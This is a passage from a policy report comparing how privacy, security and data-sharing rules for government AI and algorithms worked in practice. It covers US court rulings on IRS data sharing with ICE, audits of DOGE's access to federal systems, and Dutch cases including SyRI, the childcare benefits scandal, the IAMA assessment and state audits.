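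These figures are consistent because Romo counted only the people for whom ICE had supplied a visibly deficient address, while the judge counted everyone whose address the IRS hadn't checked. The judge's figure is the better measure of how often the IRS skipped a legal condition. Romo's is a rough minimum for how often a check would have found a problem, since an address can look complete but belong to someone else.

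The Treasury had told Homeland Security about the error on 23 January and asked for help disposing of the affected data. Homeland Security and ICE replied that they would follow the law and the agreement. *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE* (Schilling and Slowey, 2026) reports that both also said they would obey court orders not to inspect or use the data.

### The injunctions

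Two courts had intervened by then. On 21 November 2025 Judge Kollar-Kotelly suspended the IRS's address-sharing policy and allowed further sharing with ICE under the exception only "in strict compliance" with it. The IRS must also notify the court before it shares anything. On 5 February 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts barred ICE and Homeland Security from viewing, copying or using the data they had already received.

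The second order matters because the first couldn't undo the August transfer. ICE wasn't a party to the Washington case, and stopping future sharing doesn't delete the addresses ICE already has.

Kollar-Kotelly also had to decide whether the sharing had harmed the organisations that sued. One of them, the Center for Taxpayer Rights, gives low-income people free or cheap help. It had held only a tenth as many events as the year before, and its cases for immigrants who file taxes without a Social Security number had fallen from 14 to one. The judge accepted that the new policy was the likely cause. That is plausible, but the figures come from a plaintiff, and the wider immigration crackdown may also have kept people away. The IRS used to argue that exceptions to confidentiality weaken the promise on which voluntary tax filing depends.

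### Why the government won one appeal and lost the next

The same federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on the sharing twice in 2026. Both rulings were unanimous. The first favoured the government and the second went against it, mainly because the judges were answering different questions:

| | 24 February 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* |
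| What the court examined | The text of the agreement | The procedure the IRS actually used |
| Whether the court could review it | No, because the agreement had no legal effect of its own | Yes, because the procedure departed from the agreement |
| Main legal question | May the IRS share an address and nothing else? | Did the IRS meet the conditions for sharing one? |
| Answer | Probably yes, if the request is valid | Probably not |
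| Result | No injunction | Injunction stays in place |

In the February case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, immigrant groups argued that an agency could get an address only with a court order and only along with other tax information. The court rejected both arguments because neither requirement is in the statute (Edwards, 2026). Senior Judge Harry Edwards added in the opinion that "not any random address will suffice". By then the judges knew of Romo's admission, but the groups had challenged only the agreement's wording, so the court didn't rule on what the IRS had done. It said it expected the agency to keep its promises about addresses in future.

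The ruling had limited practical effect because both injunctions remained, though Attorney General Pam Bondi called it "a crucial victory", the Washington Examiner (2026) reported. The government's lawyer had conceded that sharing on this scale was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026).

The September case was about the transfer itself. Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for the court, found at least two likely violations. ICE didn't have to supply the taxpayer's address, and the data went to people who weren't working on the investigations. ICE had named one employee for more than a million investigations. The government had argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of data. Kollar-Kotelly had already rejected this, reasoning that the phrase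 doesn't cover someone who merely passes the information on.

Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE* mentions a third defect, that ICE could get data without explaining its relevance to an investigation. Public Citizen's lawyers represented the groups that lost in February, but its account fits the statute's conditions.

Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". This objection is very close to a demand for human oversight, but it is based on a tax law passed in 1976. The government complained that the injunction hindered criminal investigations. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reported that the court called this "a gripe with Congress". The court also warned that officials face civil and criminal penalties if they wilfully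 break the confidentiality rules.

The two rulings are compatible. The IRS may share an address in response to a proper request, but it probably broke the law by not checking whether the requests were proper. Judge Patricia Millett joined both rulings. Bloomberg Law's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court* reports that, at the hearing in the second case, she asked why Romo's declaration didn't describe the government's real policy. Both rulings concern temporary orders, so they decide only who is likely to win.

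The data sharing agreement contained most of the right safeguards, so an auditor who read only the agreement would not have seen that the IRS failed to apply them. The failure came to light only once the plaintiffs could challenge the IRS's conduct, and much of the proof came from records that the court ordered the government to produce.

### The appeal in Massachusetts

The government has also appealed the Massachusetts order, which stops ICE from using the addresses. According to Thomson Reuters, the government relies heavily on the February ruling in its brief and argues that the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, would create a conflict between circuits if it decided otherwise. That argument has been weaker since September, when the D.C. Circuit itself ruled against how the IRS had carried out the agreement.

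At a hearing on 7 October, the First Circuit's judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

### What auditors could learn about DOGE's access

GAO had a harder time establishing what happened with DOGE. From March 2025 to September 2026 it examined six agencies, asking which systems their DOGE teams could use and whether the teams followed security rules. It published the results on 29 September 2026:

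| Agency | Which systems DOGE could use | Whether the team followed security rules |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial answer | Limited evidence |
| Education | Partial answer | Limited evidence |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial answer | Limited evidence |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Partial answer | No answer |
| Small Business Administration | No answer | No answer |
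| Veterans Affairs | No answer | No answer |

The four agencies that answered reported access to more than 23 systems, which held personal information and managed contracts, grants, staff and money. GAO couldn't tell whether team members were able to view personal details or change records.

The evidence that agencies had followed security rules was incomplete. GAO found that five of the six team members at the Education Department had signed the department's rules for using IT systems, and the department ignored repeated requests for the sixth signature. The financial protection bureau showed that six people had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but gave no evidence that the rest of its team had completed the training. The securities regulator cited a 2017 background check but did not confirm that the person had passed it.

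Agencies gave various reasons for withholding information. The oceanic agency's lawyer said that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. Three other agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information, and the financial protection bureau complained of an "undue burden", according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). GAO replied that it had a legal right to the information and had routinely obtained similar information from these agencies.

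Congress can't confirm that the agencies protected the data, though none of this proves that anyone misused it. Veterans Affairs' refusal to tell auditors who can log in to its systems is particularly striking, because the department had done more than most to document safeguards for its AI by the April 2026 deadline.

GAO learned more in two earlier audits, published in April 2026. At the Treasury bureau that makes the government's payments, the DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems between January and April 2025. The bureau hadn't fully applied its security and privacy controls, and as a result one team member failed to secure information properly. The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations but had carried out none by September. At the National Labor Relations Board, a DOGE team had asked for access to staff records, but GAO found no evidence that it used them.

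### The ruling on federal personnel records

On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote, of the federal district court in New York, ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had illegally given DOGE access to records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers. Workers and their unions had sued in February 2025 and won a temporary order that June, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

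The case depended on whether DOGE needed the records, because the Privacy Act of 1974 generally lets an agency show personal records to its own staff only if they need them for their duties. The government said DOGE was there to modernise OPM's technology. Cote found no credible explanation of why this required access to personal details when earlier modernisation projects hadn't. She also found that OPM had disregarded good cybersecurity practice. Applying the principle of data minimisation would also mean asking whether the purpose required the data.

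The government also argued that the case was moot because DOGE's temporary organisation had closed in July and OPM had new procedures. Cote disagreed, because the rest of the order that created DOGE was still in force. She added that OPM's compliance steps seemed timed to deadlines in the lawsuit, which made them poor evidence of a real change in behaviour.

Many DOGE staff had left by the time of the ruling, and OPM had withdrawn their access. Cote hadn't yet decided on remedies. The workers want the court to order the deletion of any data that DOGE extracted. That would be harder than closing accounts, because someone would first have to find out what DOGE copied and where it went. Earlier in October, the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a separate case on whether DOGE can keep its own records secret.

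### Whether anyone relied on an AI ethics text

The reported grounds for these decisions don't include any AI ethics texts. The judges applied the tax code, the Privacy Act and administrative law, much as a Dutch court applied a human rights treaty to data linking. GAO checked training, signatures and background checks against ordinary security rules. The IRS officials who twice refused ICE relied on section 6103.

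This data sharing provides little evidence about how well AI guidelines work on AI, because most of it fell outside their scope. Even where M-25-21 applies, it gives the public no rights, so a plaintiff would gain little by citing it. But the sharing does suggest that AI guidelines' promises on data sharing offer little protection against the largest transfers, which may need nothing more advanced than a matching program.

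The IRS's internal manual was more specific, stating that "[r]equests for addresses only are invalid". The immigrant groups relied on it in the February case, but the court gave it little weight because the manual doesn't have the force of law.

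## The Netherlands: a court ruling on data linking, a human rights assessment and state audits

In the US tax cases, judges asked whether officials had obeyed a statute, but in February 2020 a Dutch court set aside part of a statute because the data linking it allowed intruded too far on private life. About a year later, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The Netherlands has since produced a human rights assessment, a public register and a framework for government algorithms, and its state auditor has examined what agencies actually do. So far, the law has changed practice more than the voluntary instruments have, but it has mostly been applied late.

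### How SyRI linked records

SyRI, the Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked government files to find people who might be committing welfare, tax or labour fraud. Dutch agencies had linked files this way for years before SyRI got its own statutory basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, and the privacy regulator objected.

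The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run a SyRI project.
2. They supplied their files, and a processing agency replaced names with codes and linked the records.
3. Software compared the linked records with a risk model. Each sign of possible fraud earned points, with more points for rarer signs, and a score that reached a set threshold produced a potential hit.
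4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the decoded data and removed hits they considered false.
5. The minister sent a "risk report" on each remaining person to the bodies that had asked for the project. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could request it.

One sign of possible fraud was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. A risk report couldn't be the only basis for a penalty, but it marked someone as worth investigating. The state had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or that a report on them existed.

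### What the court accepted and what it rejected

Civil society groups sued the state under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. An interference is necessary only if it is proportionate, meaning that the benefit to the public justifies the intrusion.

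The court agreed with the state on several points. It found that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, since welfare fraud alone cost €500 million to €1 billion by the state's uncontested figures. The groups argued that SyRI's projects hadn't worked, but the judges held that the state didn't have to prove in advance that the system worked. They also accepted risk profiles in principle.

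The state lost on transparency and on the amount of data. The law did not specify which facts indicated a higher risk, how the model worked or how it had been validated. The state told the court about the points and the threshold but kept the indicators secret, so the judges couldn't check them. The subject of a risk report couldn't defend themselves against it either.

Secrecy also prevented the judges from assessing whether SyRI discriminated. Agencies had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but it found that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards against discrimination were adequate. It also found that the analysts' check for false hits was not enough, because the final selection was secret too.

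On data minimisation, the judges wrote that it was "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each participating body assessed whether its own files were necessary, but no independent reviewer considered the combined files before a project began. A national steering group gave non-binding advice, and its members came from the bodies that wanted to catch fraud.

The state had completed a data protection impact assessment for the SyRI law as a whole and argued that individual projects didn't need their own. The court was unconvinced, partly because there had been only five projects since the law took effect.

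SyRI had many of the safeguards that ethics guidelines recommend, including coded names, deletion dates, confidentiality duties and a human check. The court weighed them together and found them insufficient, a conclusion that a team checking safeguards off a list could easily have missed. The court relied on transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation, principles that also appear in ethics guidelines but were binding in this case under a treaty.

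The judges removed the legal effect of only the SyRI provisions, leaving in force the general clause on sharing data to combat fraud. They also refused to order the state to publish the risk models or destroy all the data it had collected.

### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

Parents in the Netherlands apply to a department of the tax authority for help with childcare costs. From 2013 the department used a self-learning model with dozens of indicators to select applications for a manual check. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationality, in combination with other indicators, made a check more likely.

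The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) that the department had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities, included nationality in the risk model, and looked up people's nationality when investigating organised fraud. None of this was necessary for its work. The regulator also found the use of nationality in the model and the investigations discriminatory. It estimated that the violations had affected hundreds of thousands of people, possibly more than a million.

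The regulator found that the department could have achieved the purpose of the risk model with less intrusion. A data minimisation rule therefore already covered the central error, and a guideline that only repeated the rule would have added little.

A second case concerned a blacklist on which the tax authority recorded suspected fraud. According to the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022), a notice on the website of the EU's data protection board, much of the information was wrong, and the tax authority had registered people as possible fraudsters because of it. The regulator fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax authority, in both cases:

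| Case | Violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits, November 2021 | Keeping Dutch citizens' other nationalities | €750,000 |
| | Using nationality in the risk model | €1,000,000 |
| | Using nationality to investigate organised fraud | €1,000,000 |
| Fraud blacklist, April 2022 | No statutory basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| | No specific purpose set in advance | €750,000 |
| | Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
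| | Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| | Waiting over a year to ask the internal privacy adviser about the risks | €450,000 |
| | Keeping data far too long | €250,000 |

WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reported that staff had also been told to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, a kind of discrimination that did not require an algorithm.

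The fines totalled €6.45 million, but they came out of public money, years after the harm. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros in benefits. The department had removed nationality from the risk model three years before the first fine. The regulator's inquiries, which began in 2017, may have contributed to this, although the department initially misled the regulator. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority told the regulator that the department held no data on Dutch applicants' other nationalities and didn't use nationality to select people for checks. An official corrected these statements only in April 2019.

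An earlier case is a better test of what advice can do without a penalty. In 2012 the regulator advised the government to stop recording Dutch citizens' other nationalities unnecessarily. From January 2014 the national population register no longer recorded them for new entries. The advice may have contributed to that change, but the benefits department kept its old copies of this data until June 2020.

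### What the government built afterwards

Utrecht University developed the 2021 Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), or human rights and algorithms impact assessment, for the interior ministry. In 2022 central government agreed that its organisations would assess the human rights effects of new high-risk AI. This went further than a guideline, but organisations could choose to use the IAMA or a similar method.

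The government also created a public algorithm register after the childcare scandal, and an Algorithm Framework. According to a government answer published by the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025), the framework summarises the legal duties that already apply, including those on privacy and discrimination, and brings together tools for meeting them. It doesn't create new rules, though officials could use it to find existing ones they didn't know about.

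The Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's privacy regulator, gained a wider role in early 2023. Its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* describes it as the national coordinator for identifying risks, giving advice and helping regulators work together on algorithms. This role is different from its power to impose fines, which comes from data protection law. In the winter of 2023–24, the authority noted that the register was growing and called for a concrete proposal to make registration compulsory for high-risk government systems.

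### How a team works through the IAMA

The IAMA is a set of questions for a team to discuss. Unlike Canada's assessment, it doesn't turn the answers into a score that determines which safeguards are required. It covers simple rule-based algorithms, so an agency couldn't avoid it by arguing that a system like SyRI isn't AI.

The current version came out in February 2026. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, the official guide, recommend at least two participants who understand the technology, a lawyer, and a chair with no stake in the project. The team should meet over several days, while it can still change the design. It works through four parts:

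| Part | What the team discusses | What the benefits agency would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The problem, measurable goals, legal basis and who is responsible | What exactly counts as hidden earnings, and which law permits the project |
| What? | Data, bias, accuracy, ownership and security | Why the model needs each field in the tax records |
| How? | Decisions based on the output, human oversight and effects on people | What happens to a claimant after a high score |
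| Human rights | Rights affected, relevant law, the seriousness of the intrusion and its justification | Why catching more fraud justifies examining these people's records |

The data questions require the team to justify every piece of personal data by what it adds to the result. Gerards and colleagues warn that extra data may improve accuracy slightly but make the outcome harder to explain. The team also considers where the training data came from, whether anyone has criticised or withdrawn it, and whether it fits the new purpose. The benefits agency would have to explain why it needed, say, the eighth year of a person's earnings records. It could no longer defend its request by saying that earnings are generally useful for finding fraud.

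The security question is weaker because the team judges whether a system is "sufficiently" secure by the organisation's own standards, so an agency with poor standards could pass.

In the third part, the team considers function creep, in which an organisation gradually starts using a system for another purpose. Gerards and colleagues give the example of an office entry system that managers later use to see who arrives late. For the tax records, the equivalent would be a manager using the fraud model to decide which parents to visit at home. Where an algorithm uses personal data, the team also checks whether a data protection impact assessment is needed. If so, the team pauses the IAMA, completes that assessment and adds its main answers to the IAMA.

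Some answers should stop a project. The organisation must not use an algorithm if it is likely to interfere with people's rights and has no clear legal basis, or if nobody can settle who is responsible for it. But the team doesn't need an independent reviewer to agree with its answers.

The fourth part resembles the Hague court's test, but it lets a team skip the questions about seriousness and justification if specific legislation already settles whether an algorithm is compatible with a right. That would have been risky for SyRI, because a team could have pointed to the SyRI law. Gerards and colleagues do tell teams to read legislation in light of court rulings, so a good lawyer might have raised the problem anyway.

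The IAMA also supports the argument that early guidelines can matter through what people build from them. Its English edition, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), refers teams to the EU expert group's ethics guidelines when they discuss a project's goals. An official who would never have read the guidelines could encounter their ideas in a meeting about a particular system.

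### What fifteen trials showed

Between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, government bodies tried the IAMA on 15 of their algorithms, according to Utrecht University's *Report publication FRAIA in action* (2024). Staff from the university and a government technology team ran the trials. Many participants were sceptical beforehand but positive afterwards, according to PrivacyWeb's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*. They valued hearing from lawyers, ethicists and technical staff in the same discussion, but found that the process could take a lot of time and that some questions were less relevant to their case.

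This is useful evidence that the meetings can work, but a good discussion may still leave the algorithm unchanged. The university was also testing its own tool, with experienced facilitators. An agency that gives the form to one busy project manager might get a much worse result.

The trials helped change the IAMA. The 2026 version is shorter in places and marks the questions that the EU AI Act will make compulsory. Organisations don't have to redo assessments they completed with the old version. As with UNESCO's trial, the clearest documented change was to the questionnaire.

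### The audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, didn't rely on agencies' opinions of their own systems. It developed a set of basic requirements in 2021, because the government had none, and then tested nine algorithms against them. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), auditors chose algorithms in current use that affected many people or carried a high risk, from different policy areas. Three met all the requirements:

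| Organisation | Use of the algorithm | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Match traffic fines to number plates | Passed |
| Driver testing office | Decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Check benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Check whether foreign nationals are already registered | No agreement on responsibilities after outsourcing |
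| National Office for Identity Data | Assess passport photos | Same problem; no independent check of the algorithm and no assessment of data protection |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Decide on pandemic support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department | Award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

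Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This was the most widespread failure the auditors reported, although controlling access is an ordinary security task that long predates AI. The benefits department involved in the childcare scandal was still among the organisations with weak controls, though this audit concerned a different benefit.

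The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly because they were risky, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms fail. But it is stronger evidence about those nine than a completed questionnaire would be, because outsiders checked them.

The minister responsible for digital government promised action at once, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). It also warned against switching algorithms off too readily. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

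### The 2024 survey and what followed

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations about the AI systems they used or had used. All 70 answered and reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in regular use, 167 were experimental and 141 had been shut down.

The organisations said they had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half their systems. Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the public register. Even if all 22 were in regular use, the register was missing more than four-fifths of the systems in regular use. The organisations also didn't know whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals beforehand.

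These figures don't show how many organisations broke a rule. About two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text. The government later told parliament that not every AI system has to be in the register. Organisations may also have assessed the risks of only their most sensitive systems. But they were reporting on themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate the gaps.

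Organisations classed most of their systems as "minimal risk", and the auditors found they had an incentive to do so. High-risk systems will face stricter rules under the AI Act, so a lower risk rating means less work, as it did for US agencies that decided a tool wasn't high-impact. Ewout Irrgang of the Court of Audit told the broadcaster NOS that he was concerned about organisations underestimating the risks (DutchNews, 2024).

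Problems continued after the survey. In February 2026, DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* reported that the service had used flawed algorithms to judge whether offenders were likely to reoffend. In July, a Dutch technical agreement gave organisations practical steps for testing profiling algorithms for bias, according to Digital Government, a government website. On 23 October, the website announced new research by the government's internal auditors on how organisations apply the Algorithm Framework and the register, including what works and what needs improvement.

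### What the EU AI Act turns into law

The AI Act will make parts of this voluntary system legally binding, but only for AI, and mostly for high-risk AI. Its bans on certain practices, including harmful forms of social scoring, have applied to public bodies since February 2025. Dutch officials had planned for the main high-risk duties to begin in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for areas such as public benefits to December 2027.

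| Subject | Dutch practice before the duty applies | Duty on a public body using high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | IAMA or a similar assessment, by agreement within central government | Assess effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the supervisory authority |
| Public register | The government encourages registration | Register the use in an EU database, with a restricted section for areas such as policing and migration |
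| Human oversight | A topic in the IAMA | Assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority |
| Informing people | Depends on other law | Tell people when high-risk AI makes or helps make decisions about them, with some exceptions |
| Data minimisation | Already compulsory for personal data | Remains a duty under data protection law |

For the fundamental rights assessment, a public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and how complaints will work. Gerards and colleagues have marked the matching questions in the IAMA. The fundamental rights assessment doesn't require the IAMA's field-by-field justification of data, so public bodies still need to apply data protection law.

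The Act would cover the childcare model more clearly than SyRI, the other Dutch failure. The childcare model learned from data and helped select people for checks on a public benefit, and the European Commission considers such systems high-risk. The state told the court that SyRI's model was a simple decision tree with indicators that people had chosen. Such a model may not count as AI under the Act. A similar system today could therefore fall outside the new duties even if it linked as many files, though the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply.

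As adopted in 2024, the Act gives public authorities longer to make existing high-risk systems comply, until 2 August 2030. Each EU country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies under the Act.

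## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and what research across countries adds

The seven national cases differ in how binding the text is, who checks compliance, and what happens when the text isn't followed. The table's last column gives the highest level of change supported by good evidence: a document exists, staff follow a procedure, or decisions change.

| Case | Binding force | What the text asks on privacy, security and data sharing | Who checks | Cost of failure | Highest level of change |
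|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ethics guidance and councils | Guideline | Keep unpublished information out of public chatbots; justify each data field; put security and deletion in sharing agreements | The organisation itself | None under the guidance | Document |
| UK register | Binding policy for central government, voluntary for councils and police | Describe the data, who can access it and any sharing agreements | Mostly the department itself | Possible trouble getting funds | Procedure |
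| Australian AI statements | Binding policy | Follow existing privacy and security rules; no duty to list the data used | A central agency that doesn't validate the contents | None stated | Document |
| Canadian impact assessment | Binding policy | Score the data's source, sensitivity and sharing; report on the privacy assessment | The department, with expert reviewers above the lowest level | Treasury Board measures | Procedure |
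| US high-impact AI | Binding policy | Describe the data and the effects on privacy; monitor for breaches of privacy law | A reviewer inside the agency | Must stop using the AI | Decision, with an uncertain cause |
| US data sharing | Statute | Release tax data only on set conditions; show records only to staff who need them | Courts and the audit office of Congress | Court orders; criminal penalties for wilful disclosure | Decision |
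| Netherlands | Treaty and statute, plus voluntary assessments | Use only necessary data; limit its purpose; keep it secure | Courts, the privacy regulator and the state auditor | Fines; a law can lose its effect | Decision |

The Dutch rating reflects the law; the voluntary human rights assessment alone would be rated only "procedure", because its trials led to good discussions but no documented change to an algorithm. The rating for US high-impact AI depends heavily on Veterans Affairs, which withdrew four tools around the deadline without explaining which safeguards they lacked.

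### Mandates, statutes, audits and staff

A mandate best explains why the documents exist. The British register grew from about six records to 125 in the two years after the government announced that central departments had to publish. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) puts the latest total at 131. Few councils and police forces, which don't have to publish, have done so.

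Mandates had less effect on decisions. Of the four binding policies in the table, only the American one shows evidence of having changed decisions. It also has the clearest penalty, because if a safeguard is missing, the agency must stop using the tool by a fixed date. Even so, two agencies admitted keeping tools running without all the safeguards, and others relabelled tools so that the rule no longer applied.

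In the two cases with the clearest changes, the US data sharing case and the Dutch case, someone outside the agency used a statute to challenge a particular practice. Campaign groups, unions and taxpayers' organisations sued, or a regulator investigated, and a court or regulator could then demand records and impose a consequence. Having a law in force doesn't by itself explain the changes, because all five countries had privacy or data protection law. It covers a British social worker who pastes a child's case notes into a chatbot, just as it covered the Dutch benefits department.

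Statutes made it possible to stop the practices in these cases but did not reliably prevent them, and legal action also tended to come late. American courts intervened only after the tax agency had sent people's addresses to immigration enforcement, and the Dutch regulator issued its fines years after the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme broke social security law from the start.

Outside audits improved information more often than conduct. Dutch auditors found that six of nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to an algorithm and its data, a problem no self-assessment had made public. But some of the organisations' responses worried the auditors, and a US Treasury bureau had carried out none of its auditors' recommendations after five months.

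Staff capacity is the hardest of the four explanations to judge, because none of the cases compares a well-staffed agency with a poorly staffed one under the same rule. British interviewees blamed unsafe chatbot use on shortages of money and skills, and they may well be right. But officials at the US tax agency could recognise an unlawful request, and the Treasury bypassed them by asking someone else. Their skill helped, but they also needed the authority to make a refusal binding.

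The combination most closely associated with a changed decision is therefore an enforceable rule and an outsider who can see the records and stop the practice. This conclusion rests on only two cases, both of which became prominent because something had gone badly wrong. It could miss cases where a good internal rule prevented a transfer, since those would not lead to lawsuits.

### Different results for privacy, security and data sharing

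The evidence of change is strongest for privacy. The Dutch benefits department removed nationality from its model, and a court ended the data-linking system SyRI. In both cases the legal question was whether the intrusion was necessary. A New York judge considered much the same question when she ruled that the US government's personnel agency had illegally opened its records to DOGE. Ethics guidelines contain similar principles, but the judges and regulators could apply those principles without the guidelines.

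There is little evidence that AI policies changed security practice. Most of the findings are about missing controls or missing proof of controls, such as the Dutch access lists and the incomplete training records of DOGE staff. This is odd, because security should be easier to check than privacy. An auditor can compare a list of accounts with a list of staff who need them, but has to use judgement to decide whether a use of data is proportionate. AI policies may show little effect on security partly because most of them leave it to older IT rules.

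The largest documented change was in data sharing, where AI guidelines played the smallest role. American courts used a 1976 tax law to stop transfers from a file of more than a million requests. The tax agency didn't apply the conditions in its data sharing agreement, so such agreements are weak evidence of practice unless someone also examines the transfers.

### What the Delft review examined

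*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, by Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues at Delft University of Technology (2025), compares many more efforts to make government AI responsible. The team searched a research database in March 2024 and found 1,301 records. After screening the abstracts, they read 89 studies in full and kept 21 that reported evidence about how public bodies had put AI principles into practice.

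The 21 studies describe 75 interventions, the review's term for anything an organisation did to govern its AI. Of these, 12 were policy or legal measures, such as audits and impact assessments, and 25 were internal measures, such as training or an ethics board. Another 16 involved consulting citizens or staff, and 22 were technical.

Gagua and colleagues used realist synthesis. They traced how people in a particular context respond to an intervention and what outcome follows, rather than averaging the effects of, say, all training courses. The method suits this subject because the same form can be useful in one agency and a nuisance in another.

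Transparency was the most common intended outcome, with 26 instances, and failure of accountability was the most common unintended one, with 28. This suggests that an agency can become more open about its AI without anyone becoming answerable for it. The counts aren't success rates, because one intervention can have several outcomes and researchers may be more likely to write about a system that caused trouble.

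The review's search took place before Australia's policy, the current US memo and the British rules on which tools need a record, so its evidence is mostly about earlier rules. Its coverage is also uneven. Nine of the studies involve the Nordic countries, and all of the studies were published in English.

### How impact assessments became symbolic

Three of the studies, from Denmark, the UK and the Netherlands, covered impact assessments. The assessments improved transparency and privacy protection while teams were designing their systems. These gains eroded once the systems were in use, because the organisations prioritised documentation over action. Gagua and colleagues call this a drift from proactive to symbolic compliance.

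The benefits agency in the invented fraud-model example could drift in this way without anyone intending to deceive. Its team completes an assessment while the design is still open, and cuts the request for tax records from ten years to two. The model goes live, and the people who wrote the assessment move to other projects. A year later, a manager adds three more years of records to improve accuracy. Nobody reopens the assessment, or someone edits it to describe the new dataset. Either way, the file is complete but no longer limits what the agency does.

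Gagua and colleagues explain the drift with an idea from the study of institutions. An organisation under outside pressure may adopt a practice because it looks legitimate, but keep it separate from daily work. The pressure is especially strong when the practice is new and there are no settled norms. Deadlines can make this worse by pushing agencies towards quick fixes.

This finding complicates the case for mandates, but leaving agencies alone didn't work either, since the British register stayed almost empty when they had no firm duty to contribute. A deadline can get the first assessment written, but someone then has to use it, for example by refusing any new data field until the team updates the assessment.

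Symbolic compliance is hard to identify from outside, because an assessment that changes nothing may have correctly found that nothing needed to change. Plausible examples include Australian agencies that copied a model statement almost word for word and American agencies that answered questions about safeguards with "in progress". Gagua and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their review, because the original studies rarely explained why people responded as they did and the reviewers had to infer the reasons. They also don't count how many of the early privacy gains disappeared. Three studies are enough to show that the drift happens, but not how often.

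### Cases in which the safeguards helped

The most relevant counter-example for privacy is AuroraAI, a Finnish government programme to help people find suitable public services. Its multidisciplinary ethics board supported using anonymised data. This is close to the third level of change, because the choice of data affects everyone whose records the system uses. But the board started late, which limited its influence, and its support for anonymised data doesn't prove that the programme would otherwise have used identifiable data.

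In another case, experts checked an employment service's system every quarter, and the system became fairer. Regular checks are harder to turn into a formality than a single assessment, because the experts see what the system has done since their last visit. Audits also supported accountability in Spain and the Netherlands, where regulation was stronger and organisations had the capacity to respond.

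In one of the Finnish studies, internal discussions helped participants agree on data-sharing protocols, but competing priorities left them unable to decide some questions. Involving everyone in these discussions can therefore delay a project that would benefit people, even if it helps settle the terms of sharing.

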